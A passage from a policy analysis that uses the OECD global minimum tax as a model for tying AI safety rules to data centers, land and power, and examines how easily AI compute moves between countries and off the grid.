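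The undertaxed profits rule divides uncollected tax among countries according to things that are fairly hard to move. Half of each country's share depends on the group's employees there, and half on the book value of its tangible assets there. Suppose nobody has collected the $8.5 million from the first example, and two countries, P and Q, apply the rule. P has 60 percent of the group's employees in the two countries and 20 percent of its tangible assets there. P's share is the average, 40 percent, so it collects $3.4 million and Q collects $5.1 million.

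This is close to the old American state formula without its one-third weight on sales. States abandoned that formula because a firm could cut its total tax by moving its plant to a state that had dropped it. The undertaxed profits rule avoids this problem because its formula counts only countries that apply the rule, and their shares always add up to 100 percent. If Q repeals the rule, P collects the whole $8.5 million. The group then saves nothing by moving staff from P to Q unless it leaves P altogether.

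P is taxing profit that the group booked in another country, and it has someone to collect from because the group has staff and buildings in P. A government can therefore use a company's physical presence to influence what the company does elsewhere, which goes further than the proposal for AI data centers. Chips again count as tangible assets, though, so a country whose share is large because of its data centers could lose much of it when the hardware leaves.

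Under these rules, a low-tax country does best to collect the top-up itself. If the host in the example declines to collect its $8.5 million, the group pays the same sum to another government, so the host loses the revenue without lowering the group's tax bill.

Ireland kept its general corporate tax rate of 12.5 percent but tops up large multinationals' tax to 15 percent, and Haufler and Kato list Bahrain, Bulgaria, Hungary, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates as having made similar arrangements. The Irish government expects €5 billion from the top-up next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. In *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026), Speck quotes a Financial Times report in which Guernsey's treasury lead says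 that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals are relocating because of the increase.

A haven's incentive to raise its tax rate depends on enough large countries taking part. If no parent country collected the top-up tax and no other country applied the undertaxed profits rule, a haven that kept its rate at zero would lose nothing.

### The negotiation

Governments took more than two decades to get this far. The OECD began a campaign against "harmful tax competition" in the late 1990s, and narrowed it after the US Treasury Secretary, Paul O'Neill, objected in 2001 to the idea that low tax rates were suspect. In 2013, at the direction of the G20, a group of large economies, it started a project on profit shifting. The Inclusive Framework followed in 2016. According to *The Tax Cartel*, a brief from ICLE, an American research center that opposes the whole effort, the OECD had no power to compel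 low-tax jurisdictions to cooperate, but they came to do so because those that stayed outside risked a place on the European Union's blacklist and closer scrutiny from banks.

In October 2021 the members agreed on the minimum tax as a "common approach." No country had to adopt it, but any that did would follow the shared rules, and every member accepted that others could apply them, even to its own companies. The tax could therefore start without unanimity. The EU adopted a directive in late 2022, the United Kingdom legislated in 2023, and the first countries began applying the rules in 2024.

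The Biden administration had helped negotiate the deal, but Congress never put it into law. House Republicans objected that the undertaxed profits rule would let foreign governments tax profits earned in the United States. President Trump renounced the agreement in January 2025, and his allies in Congress proposed a retaliatory tax, Section 899, aimed at countries that applied such rules to American companies.

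The G7 group of rich democracies gave way that June and agreed to exclude companies with American parents from the parent-country rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on the grounds that US law already taxed their profits robustly enough, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). Congress dropped Section 899. On 5 January 2026 the 147 members of the Inclusive Framework announced a "side-by-side" package that put the understanding into effect.

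### What the side-by-side package changed

The package in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) creates two main exemptions, known as safe harbours. One covers groups whose parent is in a country that already taxes both domestic and foreign profits at an adequate minimum. These groups can opt out of the parent-country rule and the undertaxed profits rule everywhere. The other covers groups whose parent country has existing laws that pass only the domestic part of the test, and it protects only the profits they earn in that country. According to RSM, only the United States qualified for the broader exemption as of 5 January, which took effect for financial years starting in 2026.

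American law sets a minimum tax of about 14 percent on foreign profits, but it applies that minimum to a group's worldwide average. Suppose an American group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 25 percent and another $100 million in a haven that taxes it at 3 percent. It has paid 14 percent on average, so it owes nothing more at home. Under the global rules it would owe up to $12 million on the haven profit. Goldstein argues in *Despite US exemptions, the show goes on for a global minimum corporate tax* (2026) that this averaging matters more than the one-point difference between the two minimum rates.

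Every group, American or not, must still pay a domestic top-up tax wherever a country levies one, so Ireland can still top up an American company's Irish profits to 15 percent. But American groups no longer face the threat that another country will collect the top-up if Ireland does not. A haven that hosts mostly American companies therefore has some reason not to levy the tax. The negotiators evidently saw the danger, because they promised a review by 2029 that will look for growing profits in low-tax countries without a domestic top-up tax and for companies that move their headquarters to escape the minimum tax.

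This outcome matters for the proposal to tie AI rules to sites. American pressure removed the parts of the minimum tax that let one country act on profits made in another, but left each country's right to tax what happens on its own territory. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a similar fight over AI rules would involve many of the same firms and the same government.

The package also gave countries more room to compete for real investment. They can now grant tax incentives based on spending or production without triggering a top-up, provided the incentives are generally available and stay under a cap. The cap is 5.5 percent of a group's payroll in the country or of the yearly depreciation of its tangible assets there, whichever is larger. AI hardware depreciates fast, which raises the cap. An owner that writes off $30 billion of chips and other computing hardware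 over five years has $6 billion of depreciation a year, so a host country could give it about $330 million a year in credits.

The compromise has held since January. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* reported in September 2026 that Trump had dropped the threat of retaliation and that several countries had gone ahead with the rules. It quotes Zorka Milin, of a corporate transparency campaign group, as saying the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. Counts of the countries applying the tax range from about 55 to more than 65.

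### The plan for market countries

Pillar One would have moved some taxing rights to the countries where customers are. For the largest companies with profit margins above 10 percent, those countries could have taxed a quarter of the profit above that margin. If a company had $100 billion in sales and $30 billion in profit, $20 billion of the profit would have been above the margin, so its customers' countries would have shared the right to tax $5 billion.

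The OECD published a draft treaty for Pillar One in October 2023, but it has never opened for signature. Under it, American technology companies would have paid more tax abroad and less at home, so the US government had little to gain. Pillar One needed a treaty, whereas governments could adopt the minimum tax one at a time through their own laws, and this probably explains much of the difference in outcomes. In autumn 2026 the participating countries asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, as Law360 reported in *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

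Some governments have turned to the United Nations, where 110 countries voted in December 2024 to negotiate a broader tax convention. The United States walked out of the talks two months later. Research by the Tax Justice Network found that the EU and the United Kingdom were among those with the most to gain from the proposed convention and also among its strongest opponents, according to Reddy (2026), in *New study shows proposed UN tax convention could see countries recover nearly...*

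### What the tax has done so far

The best early measurement of the tax's effects is an OECD working paper, *MNE responses to the global minimum tax* (2026), which compared groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. Effective tax rates rose for the groups above the threshold, and the paper found no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. The OECD estimated from the change in rates that the tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of global corporate tax receipts, according to a Reuters report on WDEZ.

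The comparison is clean, but its results apply best to companies near the threshold, and the very large companies that do most of the profit shifting are far above it. One year is also too short to see much change in factories, which companies plan years ahead.

There are only forecasts for the longer run. The OECD (2026) expects the tax to cut profit shifting by between 22.6 and 44.6 percent and to raise corporate tax revenue by 3.2 to 5.4 percent a year. It expects the average effective rate to rise by around 3 percentage points across countries and by 5.5 to 6.9 points in investment hubs, narrowing the gaps in rates between countries by about a fifth to a quarter. Companies would then have less reason to shift profits, but they would still have considerable reason to do so.

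Michel (2026), who directs tax policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes the tax in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, noting that first-year revenue was about a third of what the OECD projected in 2023. Michel expects the harm to investment to come later. The paper estimates that effective rates rise by 1.7 percentage points, and Michel uses recent research on how companies respond to tax to calculate that this would cut investment by about 8 percent. At the median semi-elasticity of 2.9 that Suárez Serrato cites, the cut would be about 5 percent. Both figures are probably too high while the exclusion lasts because, as Michel acknowledges, the tax mostly spares profit on physical assets.

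Michel also claims that governments did not need a global deal. Effective rates rose most among companies whose parent country collects the top-up, so each country could have taxed its own multinationals without an agreement. The United States did this in its 2017 tax law, after which American companies shifted less of their profit. Acting alone gives companies a reason to move their headquarters, but that seems a smaller worry for a country as large as the United States.

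### Competition for profits and competition for plants

Kern, a law professor at the University of San Diego, makes a less familiar criticism. *The Hole in the Global Minimum Tax* (Kern 2025) argues that as long as companies can cut their tax by shifting profits on paper, they have little reason to move real operations to low-tax countries, and countries have little reason to lure them with tax cuts. On this view, a minimum tax that blocks profit shifting strengthens both motives.

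For example, the factory from the previous section earned $100 million in a country with a 25 percent rate, and its owner shifted $80 million of that to a haven with a 5 percent rate, for a total tax bill of $9 million. If the owner moved the factory to country B, which taxes at 10 percent, and still shifted $80 million to the haven, the bill would fall to $6 million, a saving of $3 million a year.

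Under the minimum tax, the profit in the haven is taxed at 15 percent because the affiliate there has no staff or machines. If the factory stays, the owner pays $5 million at home and $12 million on the shifted profit, or $17 million in total. If the factory moves to B and the owner stops shifting profit, the tax is $10 million plus a top-up. If payroll and assets shelter half the profit, the top-up is $2.5 million and the total is $12.5 million, so moving now saves $4.5 million.

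In Kern's analysis, whether this makes the minimum tax harmful depends on two quantities. The first is excess profit, the profit that the tax reaches after the exclusion. The larger it is, the more governments gain from stopping profit shifting. The second is immobile profit, which would not move whatever the tax rates. Governments could have taxed it heavily, but they lose that revenue when they cut rates to compete for plants that might move. Kern finds that immobile profit is probably larger, which suggests that the tax could do more harm than good, but calls the evidence only suggestive. The OECD's first-year data show no sign of such a shift in investment, though one would be unlikely to appear so soon.

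Kern would prefer to widen the minimum tax so that it covers more of the profit on real assets. Failing that, Kern would let companies average high and low taxes across countries, as American law does. On this view, the US exemption may do less damage than Goldstein fears, because it leaves countries some room to compete on tax.

Immobile profit is much the same as the location-specific rent that gives a host government power over an AI data center. Kern adds that governments can lose revenue from this profit when they compete for mobile projects, because a government that cuts its general tax rate to win a new plant also collects less from plants that would have stayed anyway. A country would make the same mistake if it relaxed AI safety conditions for all its data centers to attract one more.

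Haufler and Kato model how tax havens respond to the minimum tax. Several havens and one ordinary country compete over the profits of companies of different sizes, and the minimum applies only to the large ones. When the minimum rate is low, havens charge every company the same rate. As it rises, they start offering smaller companies a lower rate, and eventually the ordinary country does too. When the model is fitted to estimates of actual profit shifting, havens make this switch at a minimum rate of 16 percent in one version, and at 15 percent or lower in a version where each haven decides for itself, which matches what Ireland and Switzerland did. World tax revenue in the model rises by between $149 billion and $156 billion a year.

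The model also predicts that havens lose revenue, because less profit flows to them once their advantage shrinks. So far Ireland and Guernsey have reported higher revenue. In the report that Speck quotes, the Oxford tax scholar John Vella suggests that companies may not have finished adjusting, and the Irish government expects its receipts to fall from next year's level. A threshold in AI rules could divide companies in a similar way. If international rules covered only the largest training runs, countries could compete to host the runs just below the threshold.

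### The case against harmonising at all

ICLE objects to the minimum tax because it rejects the whole idea of a common floor. Its brief draws on the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued that when people can move between jurisdictions, governments have to offer a mix of taxes and services that residents value. ICLE says competition for companies disciplines wasteful governments in the same way. It concludes that the race to the bottom never happened, since corporate tax revenue in OECD countries held steady or grew between 1980 and 2023 even though the average rate halved.

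Revenue can hold up for other reasons, such as higher profits or fewer deductions, so these figures do not show what governments would have collected without competition. They are still evidence against the more alarming forecasts. ICLE also makes a fair point about democracy, since voters who want a corporate tax below 15 percent now have less say.

Competition between countries could be useful where AI rules are merely clumsy. If one country demands a year of paperwork that catches nothing, a rival with a faster process will show that the paperwork is unnecessary. Tiebout's argument fails, though, when a lax rule harms people who live elsewhere. A country that undercuts its neighbors on tax takes some of their revenue, but one that undercuts them on model safety could expose their residents to a dangerous system they had no vote on.

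### A minimum standard for AI

Jason Piper of the accountants' body ACCA, whom Meall interviewed, thinks the machinery of the tax deal could serve other problems that cross borders. In an AI version, the country where a developer trains a model might have the first right to require safety tests. If it required none, the developer's home country could. If neither did, any country where the developer had staff, data centers or customers could bar it from operating there until it had done the tests. Waiving the tests would then no longer help a country attract developers.

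Ireland adopted its top-up tax because another country would otherwise have collected the money. A host government that tests AI models has to pay the testers and perhaps gains some useful knowledge, so it could rationally leave the work to others. Host countries would therefore have less incentive to join than they did with the tax, and other countries might have to add a threat, such as the ban in the Sanders bill on chip exports to countries without comparable AI laws.

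Countries would also need a way to measure a shortfall in safety testing. A group that has paid 5 percent tax is 10 points short of the 15 percent minimum, yet the OECD has needed years of guidance to settle how to count profit and tax. Nobody has a comparable scale for safety testing. If the United States declared its own testing regime equivalent, as it did with its tax regime, other governments would have no number with which to dispute the claim. Averaging would be worse for safety testing than for tax, because a developer's careful work on one model doesn't make up for leaving another untested.

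Timing is the most serious difference. A tax office that discovers in 2028 that a company underpaid in 2026 can collect the money with interest and loses very little. A government that learns in 2028 that a developer trained a dangerous model in 2026 without tests or proper security can fine the developer, but by then thieves may have copied the model or the developer may have published its weights. Other countries can't make up for the missed tests afterwards, as they can for unpaid tax.

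Governments can enforce some duties after training. If a developer has kept a model secure and unreleased, officials in other countries can still test it before they allow its sale, and they can demand incident reports at any time. But only two governments are well placed to enforce security during training or to stop a run partway. The developer's home country can order it to take precautions wherever it trains, and the host country can send inspectors into the building while the chips are running.

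## How easily AI computing moves between countries

The case for tying AI rules to land and power assumes that computing can move between countries. A developer that wants to escape a country's rules can ship its chips abroad, run its work on chips already there, or move its legal address.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments require companies that rent out compute to keep records on their largest AI customers, check what those customers are doing and cut off any that break the rules. They warned that if one country did this alone, customers and cloud companies might move to countries with laxer rules. The country that acted would oversee a shrinking part of the industry, and malicious and high-risk projects would be among those that left. Big cloud companies already have data centers in many countries, so some of the shift would need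 no construction. Some governments might encourage it, much as Ireland attracted companies with its low corporate tax. Heim, Fist and colleagues called for research on how far companies would go to avoid oversight. The closest evidence comes from American export controls and China's ban on bitcoin mining.

### Sending the work

The cheapest way to move AI computing out of a country is to rent chips in a foreign data center and send the program and data over the internet. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would transfer a model with 2 terabytes of weights in under half an hour, and the staff would not need to relocate.

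Chinese companies have used chips in other countries on a large scale while American export controls kept the best chips out of China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. American rules still generally allowed Chinese companies to rent computing this way in April 2026.

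In November the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, moved to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around its limits on access to American technology (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies cannot avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary, because it applies based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

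The rule doesn't stop an American developer from training a model in Norway, but security concerns might, since a developer has reason to avoid a data center where thieves could copy its model's weights. A Biden administration rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration later abandoned, would have required companies to meet standards for securing model weights before they could deploy large numbers of chips in most countries.

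### Training and serving users

Distance matters very little for training, because the chips in a cluster have to exchange data quickly with one another but no user is waiting for an answer. Power Shift Chronicles, a newsletter on energy and geopolitics, argues that distance does matter for serving users, because consumer services aim to respond within 50 milliseconds. On this view, most of the computing for American consumers will stay in North America whatever local planning boards do.

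Much AI computing can probably be done far from its users. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a signal takes roughly 60 milliseconds to go from Virginia to northern Norway and back. That delay would spoil a fast-moving game, but someone waiting several seconds for a written answer, or an hour for an AI agent to finish its work, would not notice it. Laws and contracts that require data to stay in a country may do more than distance to keep this computing near its users. Lennart Heim, who worked on *Governing Through the Cloud*, mentioned both reasons for keeping it nearby on the ChinaTalk podcast.

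So training can go almost anywhere with enough power and chips, and a good deal of the work of serving users could follow.

### Shipping the chips

Freight costs little compared with the value of AI hardware. A server that weighs 130 kilograms and contains eight chips worth $30,000 each would cost $1,300 to ship by air at $10 a kilogram, or about half a percent of the chips' $240,000 value. Idle time costs far more. If the $30 billion of hardware in a one-gigawatt data center loses its value evenly over five years, each idle month costs the owner $500 million.

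Export controls can ban a shipment outright, but they don't always stop it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s reached China in breach of the controls by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute but only about 3 percent of the world's. The breaches have therefore been large enough to matter to China, but most chips have gone where American law allowed.

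Malaysia shows how hard it is to police chips once they have left their country of origin. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Customs records rarely match between countries, but this gap is large. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, and its officials have since seized servers worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). On 1 December 2026, The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that the trade minister had asked Washington for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips because Malaysia lacked proper records. A government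 that made data centers register their chips before connecting to the grid would have at least part of such a list.

The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, though the exporter has to report the shipment. American developers could therefore still build data centers in Malaysia to escape American AI rules. The controls make compute less mobile for companies from China and some of its neighbors, but they do much less to stop the American companies that own most compute from moving it.

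A developer can also move its computing abroad without moving its old chips, by having new ones delivered there. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, if a country kept all its chips but received no new ones, its share of the world total would fall by more than two thirds in a year.

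For now, a chip shortage limits how easily AI computing moves between countries. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the AI build-out, so a developer that wants a cluster abroad may have to give up one at home. The new chips also need a building with power.

Singapore used its control of scarce land and power to restrict its data centers, and much of the region's demand moved across the strait to the Malaysian state of Johor. By mid-2025 Johor had about 5.8 gigawatts of data center capacity running, under construction or committed, roughly twice as much as a year earlier.

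### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's expulsion of Bitcoin miners in 2021 is the best natural experiment in forcing computers out of a country. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that race to solve mathematical puzzles to win coins. Researchers at the University of Cambridge use data shared by groups of miners to estimate where the machines are. In mid-2021 those data covered about 37 percent of the network's total computing power, known as its hashrate.

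China had 75.5 percent of the world's bitcoin mining in September 2019. Every year, many Chinese miners hauled their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan for cheap rainy-season hydropower. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 percent during the 2020 rainy season. By April 2021 China's share of world mining had already fallen to 46 percent, as mining grew faster elsewhere.

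China's government banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021, and the world's hashrate dropped by 38 percent within the month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the low point at 27 June. By 21 December the hashrate had nearly returned to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record.

| Share of world bitcoin mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
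|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

The zero for China is misleading. Reported Chinese mining jumped from nothing in August to 22 percent of the world total in September, faster than anyone could have built new sites. The Cambridge researchers think that many miners never stopped, or soon restarted, and hid their location until they felt safer. Some ran small, scattered operations on off-grid electricity. Four years after the ban, the mining company Luxor still put China's share at 14 percent, the third largest in the world, according to Bitcoin News.

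Not all the growth abroad came from Chinese machines. American mining was expanding before China's ban, and the Bitcoin network pays out about the same number of new coins however many machines are running. When the Chinese machines shut down, machines elsewhere earned more, which gave their owners a reason to buy new ones. In *Geographic shift*, Rauchs (2021) concluded only that some Chinese equipment had restarted overseas.

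Cryptocurrency miners moved to Kazakhstan within months, but its power supply could not keep up with them. Mining there peaked in October 2021. Power cuts and an internet shutdown then forced miners to suspend work, and the government raised their taxes and cracked down on unregistered operators.

### Why AI clusters are slower to move

Frontier AI training is harder to move between countries than bitcoin mining. Bitcoin machines work independently, so a miner can plug a few hundred into a warehouse. To train a frontier model, a developer links its chips so that they act as one computer, usually in a building designed around their cooling. It can't spread them among whatever buildings have spare power. An AI cluster also contains model weights worth stealing, and its owner needs export licenses in some countries.

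AI computing is also harder to hide than cryptocurrency mining. Many miners could defy China's ban because they were small and anonymous. The few American companies that own most of the world's AI compute have shareholders, famous names and buildings that show up in satellite images. If a government banned large training runs, those companies would probably obey or leave rather than operate in secret.

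But bitcoin miners had to find a home for their own machines, whereas an AI developer can rent someone else's.

### Changing a company's address

A company can move its legal home with little more than a shareholder vote and lawyers' fees. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* cites Delaware, the legal home of many American companies, where a simple majority of shareholders has been enough to approve a move since 2022. Tesla and SpaceX have since reincorporated in Texas. Such moves could reduce Delaware's revenue, about a third of which comes from taxes on companies registered there.

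Whether moving computing abroad frees an AI developer from a rule depends on how legislators write the rule. A rule for companies registered in California would be easy to escape, but the November export rule applies based on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, even if the company is a subsidiary in another country. American law can also apply to a company's equipment abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after investigators had trouble getting data that American cloud companies stored in other countries.

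A developer has to move its actual management to escape a rule about headquarters. Executives and researchers may not want to go, and the company would still need customers and investors in large economies. An American developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore would also lose its exemption from the new license requirement for chips there.

Inference Magazine expects AI to loosen these ties. As AI agents do more of a company's work, the company can move more of its labor between data centers, and it will choose countries for their electricity, compute and regulation. A developer whose agents did most of its research would have fewer people to persuade to relocate. It would then be tied to a country less by its headquarters and more by its data centers.

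### Where the chips are

Most AI computing power is in the United States and China, not in the small countries with friendly governments where multinationals place much of their profit. The United States had about three quarters of the world's AI computing power in May 2025 and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI's data on large clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, is that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

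This is some evidence that compute tends to stay near the companies that own it. It is weaker evidence of what those companies would do under strict rules, because the United States has imposed few AI rules that would give them reason to leave.

Large projects show that American companies are willing to build abroad. Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to the United Arab Emirates through 2029, and G42, an Emirati company, is building a campus there with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Far more capacity is planned than has been built, however. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company wants 6.6 gigawatts by 2034, but Power Shift Chronicles counts only about 250 megawatts of its capacity as solid for 2026. Data centers in the Nordic countries had a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, not much more than the New Carlisle site has today.

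The shortage of computing capacity abroad limits how much AI work can leave the United States at once. According to customs figures, countries other than the United States and China have received about 18 percent of new AI compute, a quarter of the American amount, and paying customers already use much of it. American developers could not all move abroad within a month, but one of them could probably move a single training run, because the final run for a model uses only a small part of a large developer's compute.

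### Between profits and factories

Computing moves between countries less easily than profits shifted on paper but more easily than factories. A multinational can quickly assign any number of patents to a tax haven, but a developer can send abroad only as much computing work as foreign data centers have room for. Within that limit, the work moves almost as easily as a patent. Installed clusters are hard to move, like factories, because relocating them leaves expensive hardware idle for months. New clusters are more mobile than most factories because companies buy so many chips each year that they must regularly choose new sites.

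Premise 2 therefore holds best where oversight matters most. A developer could easily avoid a rule that covered only training runs on a country's own territory by training abroad, while keeping its researchers, headquarters and existing chips at home. A rule that covered all of a developer's computing would be harder to escape, because the company would have to find power and buildings abroad for all of it.

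## Whether AI developers can do without a country's grid and land

A developer that moves its computing abroad still needs electricity and a building there. Premise 3 is that the developer cannot easily replace what a particular country offers. Besides moving abroad, a developer can get around a grid or land authority by generating its own power, splitting its computing among smaller sites, or building where the host has agreed to apply another country's law.

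### Generating power on site

On-site power appeals to developers mainly because it is fast, while connecting a data center to the grid in northern Virginia can take seven years. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, counted 59 American data center projects in mid-2026 that planned to build their own power plants. They add up to about 90 gigawatts, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the United States, and companies announced 92 percent of it after the start of 2025. Very little of it exists yet:

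| Status, mid-2026 | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 |

Three quarters of the operating capacity belongs to xAI, which trucked gas generators to its Memphis site in 2024. Thomas expects between 5 and 13 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2027, depending on permits and construction. The energy data company Enverus forecasts that on-site power will serve 22.5 gigawatts of new American data centers from 2026 to 2030 (Haubert, 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). That is a quarter of the planned capacity that Thomas found, but about 36 percent of all the capacity that Enverus expects companies to add.

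Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports 115 on-site gas projects worldwide, almost 90 percent of them in the United States. Countries without cheap domestic gas may therefore have more leverage over developers through their grids.

Most of the projects burn natural gas. The most efficient gas plants use the exhaust heat from a very large turbine to make steam, which drives a second turbine. Utilities buy these plants, but some customers now have to wait until the early 2030s for one, so data center developers buy smaller machines. GE Vernova sells a 35 MW turbine on a trailer and advertises that it can install one in 14 days. Other developers are ordering piston engines of 2 to 4.5 MW by the hundred, and one supplier turns old Boeing 747 engines into 50 MW generators.

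Fuel cells also run on gas but convert it to electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide than turbines, which makes it easier to get neighbors to accept them. In mid-2026, Bloom Energy, the main supplier, could make only about 1 gigawatt of them a year and planned to double that by the end of the year.

With solar power and batteries, a developer could do without both gas and the grid, but would need far more land. A one-gigawatt data center runs day and night, while solar panels in a sunny place average about a quarter of their rated output. The site would therefore need about 4 gigawatts of panels, covering roughly 100 square kilometers. It would also need 14,000 megawatt-hours of batteries to run for 14 hours without sun. The 350-megawatt gas plant that Meta's supplier is building in Bowling Green, Ohio, will have 678 megawatt-hours,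 enough to match the plant's full output for about two hours.

Data centers mostly use batteries for other purposes. S&P Global (2026) lists smoothing sudden swings in power demand during AI training and helping on-site gas plants run efficiently. Thomas found that developers often promise renewable or nuclear power for later but almost always build gas plants first.

### What it costs to skip the grid

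On-site power is less efficient than a utility's best plants, but electricity is a small part of an AI data center's cost. Crusoe, which builds data centers for OpenAI, agreed to pay $1.25 billion for 1.21 gigawatts of turbines from Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet and had never sold a power generator. That is about $1 billion per gigawatt before installation and fuel, compared with about $44 billion for the whole data center.

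Running costs look similar. In May 2026 Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, signed a ten-year contract with Bloom worth up to $2.6 billion in service fees, for about 250 MW of guaranteed output from its fuel cells. If the fuel cells ran constantly at 250 MW, the fees would come to about $119 per megawatt-hour. Nebius has also agreed to provide Microsoft with 300 MW of computing capacity for $17.4 billion over five years, or about $1,300 per megawatt-hour. Nebius can therefore afford the service fees even if it has to buy the gas separately.

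Reliability is a bigger problem than price. A public grid draws on many power plants, so it can lose one without blacking out its customers. A data center off the grid needs its own spare generating capacity, which is why Nebius is installing 328 MW of fuel cells to guarantee 250 MW.

Training needs less protection from power cuts than serving customers does. Developers regularly save a copy of a model's state during training, so a power cut loses them only the work since the last copy, whereas customers notice an outage at once. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe is installing about 1 gigawatt of gas generation so that large training runs can start before the full grid connection is ready. Rules tied to the grid therefore give regulators the least control over training, the stage they most want to control.

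Most developers still want the grid eventually. Meta's site in El Paso will run on its own generators for five years and may then connect, and the turbines at Abilene can become backups once the grid proves reliable. If officials attached AI conditions to grid connections, those conditions would not apply to such a site until years after its first training run. By then the developer would have a working power plant and could turn the connection down.

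### What stays fixed in a power plant

Generators are as mobile and as scarce as chips. Crusoe's chief executive told Boom that the company had "bought all the turbines we can get." This shortage slows developers everywhere, but it gives no particular host government power over them, because manufacturers can ship turbines to any country.

The fuel supply is much harder to move. Five states account for 83 percent of the planned on-site capacity, and the leading ones mostly combine nearby gas fields with light regulation. A large gas plant needs a pipeline, which needs land and permits along its whole route. The plant also needs an air pollution permit and often approval from a state board that decides where power plants can go.

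Governments have already used these powers to hold up large AI projects. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline that would have fueled a 2.45-gigawatt plant for Project Jupiter, a data center that Oracle and OpenAI plan to use. Thomas judged from satellite images that the project would probably miss its 2027 target. In New Jersey, Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant, and seven of the nine batches of computing it owes Microsoft depend on that power.

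Project Jupiter's developers also changed their design in April 2026, replacing the planned turbines and diesel generators with fuel cells, partly because residents objected to the pollution. They stayed in New Mexico, where the county had approved $165 billion in bonds and a 30-year break on property tax. The case is some evidence for premise 4, though cleaner generators are a smaller demand than outside testing of AI models.

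Other states are giving these powers up. Under a 2025 Ohio law, on-site power plants can get approval in 45 days, with no public notice or hearing. In Wyoming, some developers avoid an 18-month review by building inside existing industrial parks.

A data center with on-site power avoids grid operators but is still subject to decisions by the officials responsible for air quality, pipelines and power plant sites. Because a developer that dislikes one state's officials can try another state, the federal government has a better chance of enforcing conditions than any single state does.

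### The DATA Act

The *Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act of 2026*, a bill that U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January, would reduce federal control over off-grid power. It would create a new kind of electricity supplier, the "consumer-regulated electric utility," which could serve only new customers and would have to be physically separate from the public grid, with no connection even for backup.

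In return, the supplier would be exempt from the Federal Power Act, the main federal law on electricity prices, reliability standards and grid connections. The bill would also exempt these suppliers from any other federal requirement on matters that fall to the Energy Department or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity moving between states. If a supplier wanted to run lines along a public road, officials could review only its plans for road repairs and storm response.

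Senator Tom Cotton's office presents the bill as a way to build AI data centers without raising other people's electricity bills. Bloomberg Government's *Power Rule Exemptions for Data Center Makers Proposed in House* (2026) reported that Representative Nick Begich sponsored a House version in April. That version went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Utility Dive that utilities would probably oppose the idea because it threatens their growing revenue.

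The exemption would not affect air permits, which neither energy agency has jurisdiction over. It would limit a federal AI rule that worked through electricity regulators. If Congress passed the DATA Act and the commission later made model testing a condition of connecting to the grid, off-grid sites would not have to meet that condition, and the commission could not extend it to them without a new law.

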